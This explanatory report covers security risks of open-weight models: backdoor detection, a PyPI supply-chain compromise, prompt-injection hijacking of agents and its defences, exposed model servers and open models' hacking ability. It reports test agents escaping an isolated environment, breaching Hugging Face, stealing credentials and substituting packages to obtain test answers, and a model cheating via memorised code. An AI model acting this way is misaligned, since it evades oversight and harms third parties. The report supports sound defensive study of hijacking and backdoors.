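The method has considerable limits. Khilar does not claim that it works on models much larger than a billion parameters, and an attacker who knows the method can evade it without weakening the backdoor. Because it compares the suspect model with its base model, it would also miss a backdoor already in the base, such as one planted through poisoned pretraining data. Finding the trigger also does not provide a way to remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

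Other methods of inspecting weights have done worse on larger models. Khilar cites work on detecting poisoned add-on weights in which the AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A detector can also find phrases related to a backdoor's trigger without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that ranked such phrases first on a 7-billion-parameter reconstruction of a *Sleeper Agents* model. None of them set off the backdoor, so an auditor would have a promising lead but no demonstration that anything was wrong.

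An operator can monitor a model for signs that a backdoor is activating, rather than search for its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers reading the activations of sleeper-agent models detected imminent harmful behaviour with an AUC above 0.99. Some of these classifiers were trained without any examples containing the trigger. However, researchers had built these models for the purpose, and the classifiers may work less well on a real attacker's model. The paper also notes that specialised training has made some backdoors easier to remove, even when the defender didn't know the trigger, although ordinary safety training can't be relied on to do this.

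Cryptographers have proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who constructs the weights of certain simple kinds of neural network can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. Khilar also cites a counterargument that an auditor should be able to recover the trigger of a backdoor learned from poisoned data, because the model had to be able to learn that trigger from examples. It is unsettled which of these applies to a large language model with an expert attacker, so a clean scan is useful evidence, but not proof, that the model has no backdoor.

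### The compromised PyTorch Lightning packages

In the two best-documented incidents of 2026, attackers targeted the software and services around models, and neither incident involved a backdoored model.

PyTorch Lightning is a library that handles the routine parts of training a neural network. On 30 April 2026, somebody published two malicious versions of it, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, on PyPI, the main distribution site for Python software. The library normally gets more than 11 million downloads a month, according to Costa's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, an analysis for the security company Safety. The malicious code ran as soon as a program loaded the library, and it collected access keys.

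Lightning AI, the company behind the library, confirmed the compromise in an advisory reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026). The company told anyone who had installed either version to assume attackers had got into the machine, replace every key and password on it, and rebuild it. The advisory doesn't mention altered model files, but stolen cloud keys could let a thief reach models a victim stores online.

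Within minutes of warnings appearing on PyPI, a user posted a report about the hidden code on the project's GitHub page. When an outside researcher followed up, an account linked to the project closed the report within about a minute, which suggests that the attackers also controlled part of the project's GitHub presence. PyPI stopped the spread by quarantining both versions within hours.

By then the damage had reached at least one other company, Intercom, which makes customer-service software and had to withdraw two of its own packages that day. VPN Central's *PyTorch Lightning and Intercom packages hit by credential-stealing supply chain attack* reports that Intercom traced the cause to an employee's machine, where installing a speech-processing tool had also installed Lightning. Intercom's *Investigation continues* says the company found no evidence of access to customer data.

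It is not fully clear how the attackers got in, and Lightning AI was still investigating in its last update, on 12 May. Costa found that neither version had a matching release on GitHub and that the attacker had built them with different software from the genuine January release. Snyk, another security company, thinks the simplest explanation is that the attacker stole a long-lived upload token, a password that lets its holder publish new versions. Snyk adds that version 2.6.2 had been missing from PyPI for six weeks, so developers waiting for it had no obvious reason to be suspicious when it appeared.

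If that explanation is right, trusted publishing would probably have prevented the attack. It replaces long-lived tokens with short-lived credentials tied to a project's automated release system (Python Developer Tooling Handbook). PyPI (2026) reports that two other projects, LiteLLM and telnyx, adopted it after attackers used an exposed token to publish similar malware under their names in March. But trusted publishing relies on GitHub instead, so an attacker with enough control over Lightning's GitHub account could perhaps have started a genuine release there, although that would have left a public record.

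Checksums would have helped only some users. A project that had pinned version 2.6.1 was safe because it would not have updated to the new release. But if a project first recorded a checksum for 2.6.3, it would have recorded the malware's checksum, so every later check would have passed. Signed build records would not have helped users tell the versions apart either, because the genuine 2.6.1 had no such record.

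The database entry for Lightning AI's advisory lists the affected package as "pytorch-lightning", but the malicious-package record, OSV's *MAL-2026-3201* (2026), lists it as "lightning". Costa found no malicious release under "pytorch-lightning". Auditing tools look packages up by exact name, so an organisation that relied only on the advisory's entry could have searched its systems for the wrong package.

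### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents taking a test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards and was running the test in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's incident report, the agents got out through an unknown flaw in the service that supplied their software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the entire intrusion as an attempt to cheat.

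The agents uploaded datasets that caused Hugging Face's processing system to run their commands. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one of these machines to having administrator-level access in several groups of servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging.

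The agents do not appear to have altered any public model. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and had verified that its published software was clean. The later timeline narrowed the customer content the agents had accessed to five datasets, all apparently connected with the test. OpenAI adds that the agents changed one private code repository and proposed merging the change, but the proposal was closed before anything reached a release.

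The company whose systems were broken into reported "no evidence of tampering", based on the roughly 17,600 actions it managed to recover. The finding is credible in this case, partly because OpenAI's separate investigation describes the same events and the agents were trying to get test answers rather than influence anyone's models. An intruder with the same access but other aims might well have tried to replace model files.

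A hospital that downloaded a model that week could have compared its hash with that of a copy from June. If the developer had signed the model with a key kept away from Hugging Face, the hospital could also have checked the signature. Neither check would depend on Hugging Face's own investigation. Signatures would also help against a much simpler attack that doesn't require breaking into Hugging Face. One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, all with write access to the platform, and someone with such a credential can normally replace files in that user's repositories.

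Hugging Face detected the intrusion from a combination of security alerts in a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort them. By then the agents had been moving through its servers over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerting so that serious alarms reach staff within minutes on any day. It also closed the two routes by which datasets could run code, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

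Credentials with narrower access would probably have contained the breach much earlier. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* cites one shared credential with the highest privileges. Forkast reports that Hugging Face has since given each group of servers its own credential.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to intervene on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning in its research network. Staff traced the scanning to the same kind of test and decided the run could continue. The company didn't connect its agents to the breach until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

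The agents also tampered with software inside OpenAI by getting an internal store to keep their own program package under a trusted package's name. Any system that requested the trusted package by name could have received theirs instead, but OpenAI found no evidence that another system ran it. A system that requested the trusted package by its hash would have rejected the substitute.

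## Hijacking an application built on an open model

An attacker can take control of an application through the text it reads, even when every file is genuine. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* defines agent hijacking as placing malicious instructions in data an AI agent may take in, such as an email, file or web page, so that it does something harmful its user never asked for. Researchers also call this indirect prompt injection.

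Suppose a company runs an assistant on an open-weight model that reads invoices arriving by email and can send payments. An employee asks it to pay this week's bills, and one of the emails contains an attacker's instruction to send 9,000 euros to an unfamiliar account. If the assistant follows it, the attacker has robbed the company without stealing a password or installing malware.

This attack works because the model receives the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the text of the emails as a single input. It has learned to follow instructions but can't reliably identify their source.

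The victim of a hijacking is the person using the application, whereas in a jailbreak that person is trying to get an answer the model would normally refuse. Refusal training does little to prevent hijacking because the attacker may want the model to do something ordinary, such as paying an invoice. Hijacking also doesn't require anyone to alter the weights beforehand, as a backdoor does, so a company that installs a clean copy of the model avoids planted backdoors but is still vulnerable to hijacking.

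### What changes when the weights are public

An attacker who wants to hijack an application built on an open model can practise on an identical copy running on their own hardware. With a closed model, they have to practise on the provider's servers, where the provider may notice.

A public competition run by the security company Gray Swan gives some idea of how useful that practice is. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and that 8,648 succeeded. Every model was hijacked at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both are closed models, so keeping the weights private doesn't make a model robust. The open models were still generally easier to hijack than the Claude and GPT families.

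At a success rate of 0.5%, one attempt in 200 works. With an open model, the attacker can test attempts privately and send only the email that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they came from, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models and on several weaker ones. The first malicious email a company receives could therefore have a good chance of succeeding.

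That estimate assumes the attacker knows both the application and the model. Competitors could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, whereas an outsider usually doesn't know a company's private instructions or which tools its assistant has. Keeping these details secret may not protect much, though. In an older experiment, CAISI developed attacks in one simulated environment and found that they also worked in three others.

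Practising on an open model seems to help attackers little against the strongest closed models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. By contrast, the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attackers who practise privately are therefore most dangerous to people running the same open model or a similarly weak one.

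Companies that host a model themselves also have to supply protections that a closed provider might include, such as a classifier that looks for planted instructions. Each company has to keep up with new kinds of attack on its own.

In return, the company can do things that customers of a closed model usually can't. It can test the assistant with its own confidential emails without sending them to anyone. It can read the model's full reasoning, which leading closed providers typically hide, and monitor its activations. Dziemian and colleagues leave open whether such monitoring would catch attacks that the agent's final answer conceals.

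The company can also fine-tune the model to resist hijacking. *SecPO* (2026) describes a type of defence that puts trusted requests and untrusted data in separate, labelled channels, then trains the model on simulated attacks to follow instructions only from the trusted channel. This takes skill and doesn't make a model immune. Meta had trained one of the competition's open models, SecAlign-70B, specifically to resist planted instructions, and competitors hijacked it too.

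### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

For its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI built a simulated workplace in which the model worked as an agent with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers used 31 attacks from public sources to plant instructions for four malicious tasks in an email, a calendar event or a document. For each combination of model, task and entry point, they picked the attack that worked best on one set of scenarios and measured its success on another, as a real attacker might test attacks before using one.

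None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, but developers could have trained their models to resist those attacks. CAISI therefore also used an automated system that kept devising new attacks for each model and recorded how well the best one so far worked. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of this than the other open models, from DeepSeek and Moonshot, but fewer than the closed American models.

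The adaptive comparison is much narrower than the public one. It covered one malicious task and one entry point, with five independent runs, so GLM-5.2's ranking could change with a different task. As in the refusal tests, only the closed models ran with system-level safeguards, so the results don't show how much of the gap comes from the models themselves, or whether a company could close it by adding its own filter.

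An earlier test shows why CAISI uses adaptive attacks. Working with the UK AI Security Institute on a 2024 version of Claude, CAISI raised the success rate from 11% with the best existing attack to 81% with one developed for that model. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate also rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. The rate reached only 80% because the tasks differed widely, and some remained hard to trigger. These percentages are out of date for current models, but a low success rate for old attacks is still weak evidence of safety.

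Newer open models vary widely in how well they resist even one old attack. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's open model, Beam, with ten others. Each model faced the same planted message in 949 trials on one set of simulated tasks and 560 on another. The researchers then repeated the trials with a short defensive instruction telling the agent to treat anything it reads through its tools as data. The table shows six of the models.

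| Model | Hijacked, first set: without → with the instruction | Hijacked, second set: without → with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.2% → 0.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.9% → 0.0% | 2.3% → 0.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% → 0.3% | 3.6% → 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% → 5.2% | 38.6% → 11.6% |
| Inkling | 43.4% → 1.1% | 45.4% → 4.6% |

The comparison is easier to believe because Beam did worse than several competitors in these tests, even though Reflection AI had a reason to make Beam look good. But the attack never adapted to the model or to the defensive instruction. Gray Swan later let an automated attacker make up to 200 attempts per scenario against Beam. Individual attempts seldom worked, but the attacker succeeded at least once in most scenarios.

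A company that chooses a small model to run on cheap hardware may take on a much higher risk of hijacking. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), three older open models with seven or eight billion parameters followed planted instructions in 84 to 90% of cases, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-4o, an older closed model, followed them in 56%, so age probably explains part of the difference.

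More capable models may not solve the problem. *AgentSys* (2026) argues that better instruction-following makes models more susceptible, because they also become better at following planted instructions. In the competition data, however, models that scored higher on a science exam were hijacked slightly less often, but with 13 models the correlation could easily be due to chance.

### Limiting what the assistant can do

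The theft from the invoice assistant needs several things to happen in order:

1. The assistant reads the malicious email.
2. The model treats the planted text as an instruction.
3. The assistant requests the payment, and the payment software accepts it.
4. Nobody notices in time to get the money back.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That advice, taken literally, rules out the invoice assistant. A company that builds one anyway should assume that an attacker will eventually get past the second step.

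Least privilege means giving the assistant only the permissions its job requires. The agencies describe a procurement agent with broad access to email, contracts and financial systems, in a case where nobody reviewed the agent's permissions after the first day. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent inherits all of that access and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

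The invoice assistant needs to read one mailbox and pay suppliers the company already knows. The payment software can block payments to any account but theirs and cap the daily total at, for example, 2,000 euros. The request for 9,000 euros then fails at the third step, however the attacker has manipulated the model. An attacker who has broken into a real supplier's email account still can't redirect a payment, but might get the company to pay that supplier for goods it never ordered.

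These limits must be in the payment software, because a hijacked model can exceed a limit that exists only in its instructions. For example, Andon Labs and Reflection AI are running a trial in which Beam manages a vending business in Reflection AI's New York office. Andon Labs enforces spending caps outside the model and requires human approval for bank transfers. With these limits, the invoice company needs a person to add each new supplier and handle every bill above the cap.

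### Keeping the email's text from giving orders

Separating trusted from untrusted text targets the second step of the attack chain. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes defences that strengthen the boundary between instructions and data from those that filter text before it reaches the model and those that enforce rules outside the model.

Marking the email as untrusted and telling the model not to obey it is the least disruptive option. This helped a great deal in Reflection AI's trials and had little effect on ordinary work. GLM-5.3 completed about three fewer of the 60 ordinary tasks in one set, while some other models completed more. The model can still obey the email, though. A filter will occasionally hold back a genuine email, since invoices are full of instructions about whom to pay.

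A stricter design, used in a system called CaMeL, bases the plan on the employee's request alone. The plan might be to find the invoices, extract each supplier's name, account number and amount, and make the payments. The system opens the emails only after the plan is set. Text in an email can supply a value but can't add a step, so an instruction to forward the company's contracts has no effect.

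A false account number would still get through, since the plan calls for an account number and the email provides one. The program must also track where each value came from. Fides, another system, labels data for this purpose. The payment software could then refuse an account number from an email unless it matches the company's own records.

Following a fixed plan makes an agent less flexible. It can plan "pay this week's invoices" in advance, but not "deal with whatever our suppliers ask for", because the right next step depends on what the emails say. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that isolating untrusted text is effective but makes systems more complex and limits how well an agent can combine information from several sources. It concludes that existing defences only partly reduce the risk.

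### Approval and logs

Human approval interrupts the third step because the assistant can only prepare a payment, and an employee must release it. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final message gave no sign of it, so a hijacked assistant may well describe a theft as a routine bill. The approval screen should therefore take the recipient, account number and amount directly from the payment software.

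Having a person approve every action would remove much of the benefit of an assistant. Approving 100 payments a day at one minute each takes an hour and forty minutes, and a person who has just approved 99 genuine payments may not look closely at the next. It makes more sense to require approval for new recipients, changed account details and large sums, though this leaves smaller actions uncovered. One competition scenario involved getting an assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read. This could be expensive for the user, but a company is unlikely to want to approve such an action each time.

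Logging helps with the fourth step. It can limit how many payments follow the first, though it doesn't stop a payment itself. With a cap of 2,000 euros a day, a company that checks its payments every five working days could lose 10,000 euros between checks. Checking daily reduces that to 2,000.

A log that records only the assistant's actions may look normal, because the assistant made each payment under its own authorised identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that this can delay detection. To find the cause, investigators also need a record of the emails the assistant read before it acted. Such records are long, and Dziemian and colleagues doubt that people can inspect them effectively, so software has to pick out the unusual cases. The records also contain confidential correspondence that a thief could steal. The assistant shouldn't be able to edit its own log.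 The agencies give the example of a maintenance agent that deletes firewall logs because someone slipped that request into an order to install a security update.

### Model servers open to the internet

All of these controls depend on requests reaching the model through the company's application. But many self-hosted models also accept requests directly from strangers. Ollama, one of the most popular programs for running models locally, comes without a login. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could use. On some servers, visitors could also copy the owner's fine-tuned weights.

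Other counts are higher. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports more than 25,000 in April 2026, up from 1,139 in a Cisco scan seven months earlier, though better indexing accounts for some of the rise. OffSeq's *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* reports 175,000. Because the scans used different methods, the true number is uncertain, but it is clearly large.

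Someone who finds the invoice company's server can use its model for free. OffSeq describes criminals who search for such servers, test them and sell access to them. This lets people in the misuse chain use a powerful machine without an account in their own name. An intruder with access only to the model can't make payments, but if the server can also operate the payment tool, the intruder can request a payment directly instead of sending the email.

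An exposed server can also leak data through flaws in its software. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes a flaw that let outsiders read prompts, other users' conversations and access keys from a server's memory. Security researchers disclosed it on 5 May 2026. Ollama had released the fix on 25 February, so companies that had kept up with updates were already safe.

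Requiring a login, keeping the server on an internal network and installing updates barely make the assistant less useful, though they cause some inconvenience for staff who work remotely. These measures keep strangers away from the model, but they don't stop the malicious invoice, because the company's own mail system delivers it to the assistant.

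## From a working model to real harm

An attacker who reaches this stage has an open model that runs and no longer refuses, but they still have to use it to steal money, shut down a network or do something worse. The last obstacles in the misuse chain are defences that don't depend on the attacker's tools. For example, a cap on payments works against a human thief as well as a hijacked assistant.

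People disagree sharply about how much an open release adds to such harm. The argument that it adds serious risk has four premises:

1. The model is capable enough to help with a serious attack.
2. Attackers can remove its safeguards.
3. Existing tools do not already give attackers the same help.
4. Defences outside the model will not absorb the additional attacks.

All four have to hold for the same model and the same kind of harm. A new model might matter a great deal for hacking but add nothing for someone who writes scam emails, because older models already write those well.

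*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to test such arguments. The analyst identifies a specific threat, then describes what the risk and the defences would be without open models. The analyst next presents evidence of how much open models add to that risk and estimates how easily defenders could respond. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty. Kapoor and colleagues found that most of the misuse studies they reviewed had skipped some of these steps.

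Estimates of a release's risk change greatly when they are compared with a world without the release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 serious break-ins a year succeed with existing tools and 60 would succeed after a new open model comes out. The marginal risk is 20 break-ins, not 60. If attackers could already download a slightly weaker model that would have brought the total to 55, the new release adds only five. But ten successive releases that add five each would bring the total from 40 to 90, even though each developer could truthfully say that its own model changed little.

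### How well open models do in hacking tests

For its July 2026 comparison, AISI tested open and closed models on 70 short tasks and a few simulated networks. Eighteen of the tasks need only a general technical background, while eight usually need a specialist with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

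A shorter gap in months doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability, because the closed models have also been improving faster. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and revised this to 4.7 months by February 2026. If ability doubles every d months, a model that is g months behind trails by a factor of 2^(g/d):

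- With a gap of 6 to 10 months and a doubling time of 8 months, the factor is 1.7 to 2.4.
- With a gap of 4 to 7 months and a doubling time of 4.7 months, the factor is 1.8 to 2.8.

On these figures, open models didn't get closer in ability. The calculation is rough, since AISI may have corrected its estimate of a steady pace rather than detected an acceleration. AISI also warned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

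In Anthropic's tests, Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 built complete browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, which was then between four and five months old. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates were 12% and 14%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Barry combined several benchmarks and compared GLM-5.3's score with those of the best closed models of earlier months, which gave a gap of six to seven months. All these estimates put the gap at roughly half a year, and they show no clear trend.

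Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so results from other organizations are useful. CAISI's assessment of 17 September, which Fasano and colleagues cite, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found on 30 October that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular tested the model on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that it trailed the leading models.

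The table compares these results with those of two earlier open models. The figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 come from CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 and a joint assessment of Kimi K3 by CAISI (2026) and AISI. The ExploitBench percentages are based on milestones, which range from crashing the program to taking it over completely.

| Open model | Test | Result | Closed models on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
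| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | ExploitBench | 21% in one assessment, 24% in the other | Mythos Preview 57%, GPT-5.5 41% |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated company network, 32 steps | Step 11 on average | Best American models: step 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | ExploitBench | 32%, with no complete takeover | Best models: takeover on 20 of 41 flaws |
| Kimi K3 | Simulated company network | Step 17 on average; finished in 1 of 10 runs | Best two models: finished in 6 and 7 of 10 |
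| GLM-5.3 (August) | Anthropic's browser exploits | 50 in 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 |
| GLM-5.3 | Irregular's 13 scenarios | 3 completed at least once | Similar progress since GPT-5.2 (December 2025) |

Several of these numbers are less precise than they look. Two assessments in the same month scored GLM-5.2 three points apart on ExploitBench, so a gap of that size between two models is weak evidence that one is better. One success in ten runs is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. Individual runs can also end far from an average of step 17, since Kimi K3 finished the whole network once.

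Memorised code can also inflate a score. In another of Irregular's tests, researchers inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that has memorised the original program can spot what the researchers changed. Someone looking for an unknown flaw in real software has no clean original to compare it with, so this kind of success would transfer poorly to that task. Closed models showed the same behaviour, so memorisation distorts comparisons between models less than it distorts the scores themselves.

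### What the simulated networks leave out

AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. They were also designed to contain a route to the target, and the model started with network access. CAISI and AISI concluded from Kimi K3's one complete run that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone instructed it to and gave it access. Many real organisations have systems like these, but a bank with a security team on duty at night does not.

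How much defenders would change the result depends on how detectable the attack is. Suppose each of the 32 steps has a 5% chance of causing an alarm that staff act on in time. The chance of completing all 32 without such an alarm is 0.95³², or 19%. At 10% per step, it falls to 3%. Even mediocre detection could therefore stop most long attacks, provided the chances are independent and staff respond in time.

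Real attackers could do better or worse than these results suggest. The tests didn't penalize models for setting off alarms, so they don't show how well a model could avoid detection. AISI also did little to draw out the open models' full abilities and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It couldn't tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't keep track of a long task. If the second explanation is right, ordinary progress with agents would remove the obstacle without anyone training a model to hack.

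Irregular says its scenarios impose realistic constraints, and GLM-5.3 had to recover from failed approaches and coordinate work across several machines. It completed three of the 13 scenarios, which is therefore better evidence that an open model can complete a complicated attack than the results from the simulated networks. However, it didn't complete most of the scenarios, and all of them were simulations.

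The evidence is much more one-sided on the other capability question, whether the help is available without refusals. Attackers can remove an open model's safeguards with modest effort, and with GLM-5.3 they may not need to. The model refused none of Irregular's tasks. Epoch AI researchers used it through several commercial providers in an experiment on attacking web browsers, and didn't trigger a safeguard at any of them.

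### What attackers already had

Before GLM-5.3 came out, criminals could already hack with conventional tools, closed models and earlier open models. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out that researchers could find many of the same flaws as the most advanced models without using those models, which were often costly and hard to access. Aisle, a security company that sells AI tools, claimed that its system outperformed Mythos in several tests. But these examples involve skilled researchers, so they provide little evidence of what an unskilled criminal could already do.

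A case from the same month is more informative on that point. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a single hacker of doubtful skill who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. The attacks were partly automated, and the models did much of the technical work in response to vague requests. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine.

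This case supports both sides of the argument. It shows that AI of late 2025 could already turn a weak hacker into a fairly successful one, and open models have since reached that level, at least on AISI's simulated networks. Uren thinks the same hacker could now do this with a model running on his own computer. But the hacker got his help from closed models whose safeguards barely slowed him down, so an equally capable open model would have added little for an attacker like him when it was released.

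Open weights let attackers avoid the provider's records and account bans. This is central to Saxe's argument in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He thinks that no single task holds most cybercriminals back, and that private agents would make a larger difference by helping with many tasks, from breaking in to spreading through a victim's network. That would make a model like GLM-5.2 more useful to them than a stronger one that its developer monitors.

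The size of this advantage depends on how well the closed providers monitor for misuse. If they rarely catch anyone, attackers lose little by using the better closed model, and the open one adds little risk. As monitoring improves, more attackers have a reason to switch, and the marginal risk of an open model rises even if its ability stays the same. Better safeguards on closed models therefore reduce total misuse by less than the providers' own figures would suggest.

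The closest alternatives to GLM-5.3 were GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both already available on the model hubs. GLM-5.3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 at developing exploits, so it gave some additional help to attackers who need new ones. Attackers who rely on stolen passwords and unpatched flaws gained much less because, as Uren puts it, "workaday hacking does not require frontier models anymore".

### Known attacks, and Lambert's objection

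Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects and generally favours open models, made the best-known case against the alarm on 6 October 2026. GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month and, in his judgement, had crossed the threshold people feared in Mythos, yet nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. He also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April, with more incidents but no sudden change in kind. He wrote that warnings of crippled infrastructure were in effect a prediction, and that the evidence so far was against it.

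The missing attribution is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network traffic and malicious code that victims see reveal little about which model was used. If the model ran on a private server, no provider has logs that could identify it. Investigators learned about the hacker of the 14 companies because the security firm OALABS obtained a copy of his working files from a machine he had broken into. Anthropic reported other well-known cases, including an espionage campaign, after seeing them on its own service. Most of these cases involve closed models, which is what one would expect even if criminals used open models just as often.

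A short calculation shows how much depends on detection. Suppose someone begins by thinking it equally likely that criminals have or haven't used GLM-5.3 in a serious attack. If investigators would have named the model publicly in 10% of such cases by early October, silence lowers the estimate from 50% to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47%

If they would have named it in 80% of cases, the estimate falls to 17%. Both detection rates are invented, but the lower one seems more realistic. Only about five weeks had passed, and companies often discover break-ins months later.

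The lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence against the most extreme forecasts, because people would notice power grids or payment systems failing in many places at once even if they could not identify the model involved. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. GLM-5.3, a model of about the same strength, has since been available to both, and no disaster on that scale followed in the first two months. But a moderate rise in ordinary break-ins could have happened without anyone being able to connect it to the model.

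By the time of that second article, on 30 October, people were calling the month "Black October" because so many critical flaws had come to light within a few weeks. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance had just paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions. Lambert largely stood by his earlier view but admitted that he was "nervous about it" and that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software.

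Black October doesn't settle whether open models cause serious harm either. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026) reports that security researchers found two of the flaws, both in the programming language PHP, in audits with OpenAI and Google models. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026), attackers had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers by 26 October, but there were no reports of mass exploitation. Lambert notes that cryptocurrency thefts were common long before AI could help with them. Neither the quiet September nor the wave of flaws and thefts in October proves whether attackers used GLM-5.3.

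Less spectacular misuse of open models is easier to document. Criminals sell services built on models that don't refuse requests, and people use open image generators to produce child sexual abuse material. Lambert doesn't claim that his point covers these harms, so it isn't a general verdict on open models.

### Patching before the attacker is ready

A software fix protects everyone who installs it, whatever model the attacker uses. But in open-source projects, anyone can read the fix in the published code before the update reaches users, and attackers can see from it where the flaw is. Security researchers call the time between the fix's publication and the update's delivery to users the patch gap.

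In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested how well GLM-5.3 could use that interval. They gave it only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. The model produced working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. Each attempt had up to 48 hours, and the fastest took 12. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. The team reported this flaw to Firefox's developer, Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

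The $1,000 price excludes most of the work. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic test environment. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome and never broke into it. An attacker would have to pay a similar set-up cost once, or find someone who shares the result, and then get victims to visit a malicious website. The Chrome result shows that a well-protected program can resist the same model, though Ament and colleagues don't rule out success with better prompts or a stronger open model.

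Both browsers now ship updates every week. Suppose a fix becomes public at a random moment in the week and goes out with the next update. An attacker who needs 48 hours is ready before the update 71% of the time, and one who needs 12 hours is ready 93% of the time. With daily updates, the slower attacker would always be late, but the faster one would still be ready in half of cases. These figures understate the attacker's chances, because many fixes wait longer than one cycle and users don't install updates at once.

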